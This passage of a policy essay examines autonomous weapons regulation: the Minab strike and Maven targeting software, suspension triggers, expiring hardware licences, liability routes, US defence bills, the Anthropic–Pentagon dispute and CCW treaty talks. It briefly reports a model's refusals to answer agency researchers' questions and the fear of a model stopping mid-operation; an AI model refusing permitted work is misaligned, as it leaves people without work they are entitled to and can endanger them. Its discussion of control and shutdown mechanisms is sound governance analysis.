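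The role of AI is much less clear. According to the officials, staff entered the site into the Maven targeting software under an outdated military label, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated information, though it's unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

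Nobody has publicly established whether an algorithm ranked the school as a target, what officers could see about how old the information was, or whether they would have caught the error without Maven. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. According to the article, the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it has already identified.

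The most likely explanation is that people made the original mistake, and that Maven made it harder to catch by speeding up the work and giving staff false confidence. Reports that an algorithm identified the target claim more than this evidence supports. An independent investigator might be able to settle the question if given access to Maven's logs.

### Triggers for suspension

Political analyst Brian Hudson points out that the Pentagon does not automatically suspend the software involved in even grave civilian harm. He wants Congress to create a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of such harm would lead to a temporary suspension in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. He compares this to software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than agreed.

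Such a rule helps because nobody has to prove a crime before the pause. But Hudson also says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so a broad suspension could have stalled the whole campaign. An enemy could also fake evidence of a massacre to trigger one. After a strike like Minab, a narrower rule might require new images of every fixed target but let the software keep running.

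The airfield licence could state its triggers like this:

- **A wrongful death or serious injury:** every gun with the same software needs prior approval for each shot, until an outside investigator finds the cause.
- **A shot outside the licence's limits or after a stop order:** the crew switches that gun off.
- **Missing records of a shot:** that gun needs prior approval until the recorder works again.
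- **Two wrongful selections across the fleet within six months:** every gun needs prior approval while testers re-examine the error rate, even if supervisors stopped both shots.

The threshold is two because a single error may be bad luck. Suppose the error rate the tests support implies an average of 0.2 wrongful selections across the fleet in six months. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18%, but the chance of two or more is less than 2%, so a second error is good evidence that the guns are worse than the tests suggested. Counting the shots that supervisors stopped gives officials a chance to act before anyone dies.

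The wrongful-death rule covers the whole fleet because every gun running version 4.2 may misjudge a helicopter that flies straight at it. If the cause is a misaligned camera or a badly trained crew, officials can lift the suspension on the other guns. Suspension should take less than the 22 days California took to suspend Cruise's driverless taxis, because a gun could make the same mistake the next night. Officials can find some faults only by comparing reports from several bases, which is a good reason for the incident repository that US senators have proposed.

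### Permissions that expire by themselves

To suspend a fleet, officials have to reach every weapon, and some may be out of contact. If each weapon needs regular renewals to keep operating, officials can stop issuing them instead.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose something similar for AI chips. A tamper-proof case would hold the chip and a second processor, which could block the chip if its licence had expired or if it had missed a required update. With standard cryptography, a licence for a gun could work like this:

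1. An official writes a short digital message naming the gun, the software version and an expiry date.
2. The official signs the message with a secret key.
3. The second processor checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them, and compares the date with its clock.
4. If the licence is missing, forged or out of date, the processor blocks automatic fire.

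If each licence lasts a week and the renewal dates are spread evenly, guns would lose their authority an average of three and a half days after officials stop renewing, and the last would lose it after seven. Shorter licences would make a suspension faster, but the guns would depend more on renewals getting through.

An army in combat might refuse to depend on these licences. An enemy could disable the army's guns by jamming the renewals or bombing the issuing office, and anyone who stole the secret key could forge licences. Whoever held the key could also veto the army's operations, which is especially worrying if the holder is a foreign supplier.

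An army could reduce these problems by giving the key to its own inspectors and letting them deliver renewals by hand. A gun whose permission had expired could still fire if a person approved. But Petrie and colleagues concede that stopping a military from replacing the chip during a conflict would be very difficult. Expiring permissions therefore protect better against forgotten renewals and unreachable weapons than against a government determined to break its own rules.

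### Restoring the permission

Once investigators know why the software misidentified the helicopter, engineers can fix it and testers can fly helicopters toward the gun from every direction. An official should then restore the permission in stages, starting with prior approval at one base, and sign a statement of what went wrong and why it is unlikely to happen again.

If nobody can explain the mistake, further trials can still put an upper bound on how often it might happen, but the official should be reluctant to rely on them. If the same mistake happens again after a supposed fix, or the commander has concealed evidence, the official should withdraw the permission altogether.

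### The responsibility gap

A suspension protects the next helicopter, but somebody may also deserve blame for the first one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in the 2007 paper "Killer Robots" that there may be nobody to blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for wrongful deaths.
2. The commander did not foresee or control the weapon's particular choice.
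3. The programmer did not intend it, and could not predict everything a learning system would do.
4. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.
5. With nobody left to bear responsibility, using such a weapon is wrong.

The second premise excuses the commander too easily. A driver who shuts their eyes doesn't foresee which pedestrian they will hit, but is still to blame. If the commander opened the airspace to save time, or opened it knowing that the gun performed poorly with helicopters, the crash was a foreseeable result of that choice. The premise is much stronger if the commander followed every rule and no test had shown signs of the fault.

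The third premise shows that the programmer isn't a murderer, but people can be negligent without intending harm. An engineer who never tested the software on helicopters flying towards the gun may well deserve blame. Inside Story makes the related point that designers and users choose the settings on autonomous weapons.

The fourth premise is true of current machines, as far as anyone knows. *Warfare* notes the worry that criminal law can't encourage responsible use if the machine has no guilty mind. But the law can still punish careless people, and it can hold a maker responsible for a faulty machine without punishing the machine, as it does with faulty brakes.

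The first premise is also open to doubt. Ordinary weapons sometimes kill the wrong people by accident, even when everyone has taken reasonable care, yet few people conclude that all artillery is immoral. A defender of Sparrow could answer that autonomous weapons would make such blameless deaths far more common. This concern is fair, but whether they would depends on how often the weapons fail and how carefully people use them.

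The gap is therefore real but fairly narrow. A more common problem is that many people each contributed a little to a wrongful death. The officials who described the Minab investigation blamed a series of smaller decisions instead of a single catastrophic one. Hudson adds that Palantir can say it only supplies the platform, the Pentagon can say the software only supports decisions, and an operator can say the data arrived already ranked. Each answer can be partly true.

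### What each legal route can reach

Suppose the gun that shot down the air ambulance belonged to the US Army and was defending an airfield abroad. Then suppose American police used the same gun to guard a stadium, and it mistakenly shot down an air ambulance there too.

| Route | The killing in war | The killing by police |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | Possible for recklessness or neglect of duty; unlikely for an honest mistake | Possible if someone was criminally careless |
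| Command responsibility | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | No direct equivalent in ordinary criminal law |
| State responsibility | The United States answers for its army if it broke international law | It also answers for its police, under human rights law |
| War torts (a proposal) | The state would pay without proof of fault | Would not apply |
| Product liability | American courts usually protect the supplier | The manufacturer could be liable |
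| Civil suit against the authorities | American law blocks most combat claims | Families can sue, but face strong defences |

Criminal law is hardest to apply when nobody intended the death. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes an argument about Minab that favours using Article 92 of the US military code instead. Prosecutors would have to show only that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. Article 92 could therefore apply to a commander who broke the licence by failing to close the airspace. Police officers could face manslaughter charges for similar carelessness, though prosecutors would have to decide whether to charge the supervisors, the chief who activated the gun or both.

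Command responsibility applies when commanders knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine wouldn't help if the supervisors had made an honest mistake, because neither they nor the gun would have committed a crime. If the commander kept using the gun after the first crash without investigating, it would be simpler to charge the commander with recklessness.

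State responsibility is much easier to apply to autonomous weapons. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that an army's conduct counts as its state's conduct, whether a person or a machine performed the act. A state that gives the weapon to a militia, however, usually answers for an attack only if it had "effective control" over the attack. The conduct must also breach international law, so a state may owe the families nothing if its army took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. Even after a breach, another government would usually have to bring the claim.

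The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would fill that gap. A tort is a civil wrong that entitles the victim to compensation. Her 2016 article would make states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no person intended them. A 2022 version would make states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. The families in the ambulance case would then need to prove only that the gun caused the deaths. The obvious difficulty is that states would have to agree to pay, including those that fight the most and would therefore owe the most.

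Product liability would put pressure on the manufacturer, which is often best placed to fix the fault. But in 1988 the US Supreme Court protected military suppliers from many design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A supplier that hid test results showing that the gun misjudged helicopters should lose that protection. This defence is less likely to protect the manufacturer of a police gun. The parties might still argue over whether software counts as a product.

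Families could also sue the city under the federal civil rights law, but only if the city's own policy or custom caused a violation of constitutional rights. A decision to let a gun fire without approval is clearly a policy, so this requirement might be easier to meet than after a shooting by a single officer. Proving the violation might be harder, since a court could find that police who thought they were shooting at a drone had not used force against a person. Individual officers could claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless existing law clearly established that their conduct was unlawful, and there are hardly any cases about autonomous guns. State negligence law might offer a better claim, depending on the state's immunities.

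Something very close to the wartime case happened in 1988, when USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. Iran had also taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996, almost eight years after the crash. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

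A licence could shorten that wait by requiring the army to set money aside before activating the gun. If the gun wrongly killed someone, the army would have to pay the family within, say, 90 days. The family would not have to prove fault or give up its right to a full investigation.

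## National rules proposed by legislators, suppliers and scholars

Most American rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In June 2026 a Senate committee tried to put many of them into law. By then the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over limits the company had set on the use of its product.

### What the Senate committee approved

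The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence policy bill on June 10. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as the committee's first attempt at such regulation. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require the following of autonomous weapons and military AI:

- Operators can supervise the system, and it gives them adequate data for doing so.
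- They have a way to intervene or end an attack.
- Fail-safes let people take manual control.
- The system keeps records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The record-keeping rule would be the easiest to enforce, because an investigator can check whether a log exists but would have to judge whether data is "adequate". If the rule applied to targeting software, Central Command could no longer answer questions about a mistaken strike by saying it doesn't know whether AI was involved.

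Manual control is harder to guarantee, because nobody can take over a drone once the enemy has jammed its radio link. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out the drones that armies most want for jammed areas. The senators are very unlikely to have meant that, since they also urge the Pentagon in their draft to "maximize uses" of autonomy.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier bill by Senator Mark Kelly, avoids the problem by requiring supervision, intervention and fail-safes only as far as practicable. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the committee adopted much of Kelly's bill, including the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". But "practicable" is loose enough that a developer could leave out a stop control merely because it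 was heavy or expensive.

The draft would also ban AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would ban the Pentagon from using AI to monitor or target people in the United States, with some exceptions. Autonomous weapons could not apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This last ban adds little, because it relies on a phrase that Directive 3000.09 already uses and never defines.

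### An approval that lasts three years

The committee's text largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. Under that bill, each approval of an autonomous weapon would be valid for three years, and weapons that the Pentagon had approved or exempted under its old rules would need a new review. These terms are much closer to a limited licence than those of the present directive, under which a review lapses only if something changes substantially.

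But a weapon whose software is updated monthly would go through 36 versions in three years. Although the bill would require tests after changes, as the Pentagon's test office directs, it would also treat any "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved.

The Coons–Reed bill would start reviews earlier than now, before engineers build a prototype, but fewer people would have to agree. Three senior officials must now approve a weapon at each stage. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would decide alone at the first stage and would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs at the second. The under secretary's job includes getting new technology to the troops, so that official shouldn't be the only judge of whether a weapon is ready.

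The bill also sets out two "levels of human judgment", based on the risk that a weapon's failure would pose to human life or safety. Level 1 means little or no risk, and level 2 means moderate to high risk. The definitions don't state what a person has to do at either level.

The bill would exempt several kinds of weapon from review, including supervised weapons that intercept fast or massed attacks and target only equipment. The directive has a similar exemption, but only for defending bases, ships and vehicles with people in them.

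The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that nobody watches continuously, after finding it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives with continuous supervision. Any of Congress's defence committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. Comparing the weapon with a real alternative is a sensible test. But courts may not uphold the committees' veto, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule an official's decision.

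The bill would make the test office responsible for checking every system the bill covers, including those the office doesn't oversee today. The office had 45 posts in January, and the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, or about seven per post. The office's staff already check conventional weapons as well.

The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would let officials compare reports from different bases.

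### The House bill and other proposals

The House passed its defence bill on July 22, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft, but would leave it to decide most of the details. President Trump had already ordered an update by September 3, and no new text has appeared, so a second instruction may not achieve much.

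The House bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Both chambers want something like it, so it may have the best chance of becoming law. The House committee also proposed a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, introduced on June 2, would go further than the Senate committee's draft by also banning AI from nuclear targeting. The committee's draft would still let software rank the retaliation options that a president has only minutes to consider. But targeting software could help planners notice in peacetime that a target is next to a city. A ban limited to crises would keep that benefit and remove most of the danger.

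In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced a bill with a different safeguard. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, except in missile defence. This is a good idea, but it might not have saved the school in Minab, because people had made the outdated record that labelled it as military. The rule should also require the second source to be recent.

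The same bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentional lethal use. Because of the word "or", an army could choose oversight, the weakest of the three.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would require named individuals to be accountable for each autonomous weapon system. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the Pentagon's definition requires a weapon to select *and* engage them. The bill's definition seems to cover an ordinary homing missile, which engages a target on its own after an officer has picked it. Thousands of existing weapons could then need a named person, and officials might treat the naming as a formality.

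### Where the defence bill stands

None of this is law yet. On July 14 a motion to begin debating the Senate's defence bill failed, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. Democrats blocked it over the war with Iran, CBS News reported, and over the bill's overall cost. In November's elections Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January.

On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began moving a large package that might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that Thune said the text might come out that weekend. Government funding runs out on December 11, and some Democrats want the package to cut off money for the war.

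Negotiators can drop or weaken any of the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members arrive in January, both chambers have to start again. Starting again might not hurt these provisions, since Democrats wrote most of them and the committee's Republicans accepted them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" policy on January 9, 2026. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on keeping its limits against using Claude to power fully autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans.

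Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be important for defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for such weapons, but that a supplier could not tell the armed forces what they may do within the law. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should decide how Claude is used.

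The talks collapsed in February, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3, Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on reporting by CNBC.

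Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government went wrong by using other powers to punish the company for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

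On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because they involve different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law required bad intent too.

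Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's two main pieces of evidence were Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

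That fear is reasonable, since people could die if a model suddenly stopped planning an evacuation, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later fixed the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, though almost any software supplier could do the same.

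The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. It evidently did not consider the model too dangerous to use at all, though it may have had no replacement ready.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it because the court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

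For now, one designation is blocked and the other still applies. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much wider than the two the company has defended in public.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

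OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. It claimed to have similar red lines, but the contract language it published lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

That clause currently forbids very little. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so a Pentagon weapon could choose its own targets and still comply with both the directive and the contract. If Congress passed a stricter law, the clause would become stricter too.

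OpenAI's technical terms may matter more. The company said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and some of its security-cleared staff involved. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, but software in the cloud can still build target lists or direct drones that remain connected.

Google's terms appear to be looser. According to press reports in April 2026, its classified agreement allows the government to use its AI for any lawful purpose. Under the contract, the AI is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. Google must also help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. A year earlier, the company had dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

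Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, pushes all suppliers toward Google's approach. It directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, and to end contracts with companies that resist.

The first rule is sound. If the manufacturer could switch off the airfield gun during a raid over a contract dispute, people on the base might die, and an enemy who hacked the manufacturer could switch it off too. The second rule is harder to justify, because a supplier who refuses to sell a model for a particular weapon endangers nobody in the middle of a battle. The army knows in advance that it needs another product.

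### Whether limits on killing belong in a contract

The supplier often knows best where its model fails. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed because the wings may break off above it, and an air force would be foolish to ignore that limit. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude can't reliably tell a shepherd from a sniper, a contract that bars its use in autonomous weapons serves much the same purpose as the speed limit. A contract can also take effect immediately, whereas Congress has been arguing over its defence bill since June.

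Anthropic's limit on surveillance is not mainly about reliability, and an accurate system might make the surveillance worse. A company has no better claim than anyone else to decide questions like that. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company with the opposite views could use the same power to impose them. The public usually can't read these contracts either.

Contracts are also weak protection. When one company refuses, the Pentagon can buy from another, and it has done so within hours. A supplier can rarely see what a customer does on a classified network, so it may never learn that someone has broken its terms. If it does find out, its main remedy is to withdraw the product. People the weapon might wrongly kill are not parties to the contract and usually could not enforce it.

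The appeals court's ruling makes such limits riskier for suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that, under the court's reading of the law, the government can treat a company's restrictions on use as a supply chain risk even if the company has no hostile intent. A small firm that sells only to the military could hardly insist on a limit if it might lose all its customers by doing so.

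Suppliers should be able to state which uses they have tested and refuse to sell for any others, without being punished beyond losing the sale. Rules on whom a machine may kill should be set in law, so that they bind every supplier and armed service and voters can read them. Congress has good reason to pass such a law soon, because until it does, a contract may be the only written limit stricter than the Pentagon's own policy.

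### Two general schemes for authorising AI

Two academic proposals from 2026 would let a machine or an inspector automatically check whether an AI system has permission. Both are for AI in general, so weapons would be only one possible use.

Blycha and colleagues propose that a machine's authority should lapse when it loses its connection. The idea is part of an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", which would build legal limits into the system, partly in hardware. In the airfield gun, a separate processor could store the licence's 2 km radius, two-hour limit and software version, and block any automatic shot that did not comply with them. The commander would not have to rely on the recognition software to keep the gun within the licence.

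The scheme's weakest point is translating law into code. A processor can check a distance or a time, but proportionality can't be reduced to a number, and the hardware would enforce whatever number someone chose, even a wrong one. The scheme is therefore much better suited to enforcing the outer limits of a licence than to governing the decision to fire within them.

Saparning's "AI Deployment Authorisation Score" is closer to a certificate of roadworthiness. An assessor would rate a system on risk, alignment (whether it pursues the goals it should), harm to outsiders, control and auditability. A system that passed would get a digitally signed certificate for one field and jurisdiction. Regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators could check the signature before letting the system run, and the permission could expire or be withdrawn.

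Saparning applies the score to the EU's AI Act, American critical infrastructure and insurance. None would do much to control weapons. The EU law exempts purely military AI, and insurance policies usually exclude war. A defence ministry would have to create its own body to issue the certificates and then follow that body's decisions.

The signature also proves only who issued the certificate, and the score could still rest on 300 easy trials. Combining the ratings could hide a serious weakness. A weapon that scored 90 out of 100 on four of the five dimensions and 10 on control would average a respectable 74, even though hardly anyone could stop it. A regulator would need to set a minimum for each dimension, and would still have to decide how many wrongful deaths a passing score allows.

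## International rules under negotiation

A country's strict licensing of its own weapons does not bind its enemies. Governments have been discussing international rules in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

### A treaty that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over from war. A rule on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol.

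Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, as OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* explains. The newest protocol, which deals with clearing up after wars, dates from 2003, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The last protocol to ban a new type of weapon was the one on blinding lasers, in 1995.

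The advantage of consensus is that a rule the United States, Russia and China all accept covers the armies most likely to use these weapons.

### What the experts agreed in September

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS), had three years to write "elements of an instrument". Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a voluntary code. The group officially adopted its report on Friday, September 4, 2026, but the chair had stopped the clock, and the talks ended at about 3 a.m. on Saturday.

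The group's draft of December 2025 sets out what each element would forbid or require. States then cut and reworded much of it.

| Element | What the December draft would forbid or require | What became of it by September |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if an operator set the target's parameters | Kept, and still about what a weapon can do |
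| Unlawful weapons | Forbids using weapons that are indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or can't comply with humanitarian law | Restrictions on weapons that can't comply remained |
| Unpredictable weapons | Forbids use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Still in the July draft |
| Making and selling | Tells states not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't comply, except a few for training and countermeasures | Removed |
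| Human judgement and control | Calls for limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate the weapon in time | Kept in weaker terms |
| Type of target | Restricts use to military objects | Removed by July |
| Reviews, tests and training | Calls for legal reviews, including after changes to targeting, and for realistic tests and trained operators | Legal reviews and measures to reduce risk remained |
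| Accountability | Keeps people and states responsible, and requires states to investigate incidents | Kept, with less detail about investigations |

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States insisted on weakening provisions that most states supported. The final report no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or the need for a weapon to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Of these, explainability and traceability would have helped investigators most after a wrongful death.

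The chair removed the paragraph on making and selling weapons after a dispute over whether it should say "shall" or "should". He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Without the paragraph, the elements do much less to stop a state from exporting a weapon that nobody could use lawfully.

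Another dispute arose because the definition leaves out weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" people have chosen. OhmyNews reports that Pakistan, the ICRC and others wanted "group of specific targets" instead, because an army might otherwise treat everyone who matches a data profile as a group. The chair responded, in a statement recorded by the UN, that a group means something like a particular formation the attackers have identified, not just a category of targets. This addresses most of the concern, but the chair only gave the explanation in a meeting, and a government looking for a loophole can point to the text instead. Like the Pentagon's definition, the explanation also leaves open what happens when the formation scatters.

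States also argued about word order. "Human judgement and control" became "control and human judgement", which the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea favoured. Egypt objected that an army might claim to comply by fitting a safety device. But Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence that probably matters more than the word order. Under it, people must judge which measures the law requires and carry them out in practice, however they exercise control.

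The airfield licence would comply with nearly all of this, because it already limits the gun's targets, area, time and number of engagements. A much looser licence might comply too, if its author believed that its limits satisfied humanitarian law.

### The vote in October

On October 29, 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

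In 2025 the committee had approved a milder text by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support grew slightly even though the new resolution asked for more. The American position has hardened. The United States did not vote against the resolution on these weapons that the full Assembly adopted in 2024, when the United Nations recorded only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against it.

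These resolutions are not binding, and 163 is too high a figure for treaty support, because an "instrument" could also be a voluntary code. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that wanted to start negotiating binding rules. By November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail.

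### Five days in November

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, met from November 16 to 20. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028.

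Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and most of the later bargaining was private. On the last night the majority gave up one phrase after another. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three the conference had only a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

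The new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop this instrument and recommend its legal status. It could still become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews. But a protocol will again need consensus, so either Russia or the United States could block it in 2028.

Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, and he blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. In a Guardian report summarised by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The summary is confusing about Europe. It says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, then lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of binding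 law. Perhaps these three countries would accept a protocol but prefer a voluntary code.

Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, found that in earlier rounds of these talks, great powers consistently opposed new rules and weaker states formed coalitions against the great powers. Together, these hindered the gradual compromise that consensus is supposed to produce. In November, the coalition made most of the concessions.

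### Why some states oppose a treaty

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's position at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia said that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, and that it had heard no convincing argument for extra, preventive restrictions. It also argued that they have big advantages and can do less harm than other weapons. Russia accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose its form.

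The United States prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, it described how autonomy could protect civilians. A munition can deactivate itself if it misses, software can warn a commander about civilians nearby, and automatic defences can spare troops from having to fire back immediately. The United States worries that a ban written too early would stop such uses along with the dangerous ones.

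Turkey joined the consensus on the September report only on the understanding that the report created no new duties. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I and didn't want the report to bind it to that treaty's rules. Outside the negotiations, opponents of a new treaty also argue that adversaries would ignore it, as Britain's Al Carns suggested in May.

Supporters of new rules agree that existing law applies, but they think it is too vague. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. The UN human rights office fears that, unless states prohibit them, weapons that target people will spread to armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch and other campaigners want rules before armies come to depend on the weapons.

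The treaty's supporters have the stronger argument about vagueness. For example, lawyers still disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and a treaty could settle that. If each state could choose its own form of control, as Russia wants, other states would have hardly any way to identify a breach.

The American worry about losing useful defences is a sound argument against a total ban, but a weak one against a treaty that would still allow a gun to shoot down drones. The fear of cheating is the hardest objection to answer, because a state that kept to the rules might lose soldiers to one that didn't.

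### Four designs and one airfield

The rival proposals would have very different effects on the airfield gun.

| Design | Shooting down attack drones under supervision | Adding armed people near the fence as targets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | Allowed if the drone is military by nature | Forbidden unless a person approves each shot | Binding on states that join |
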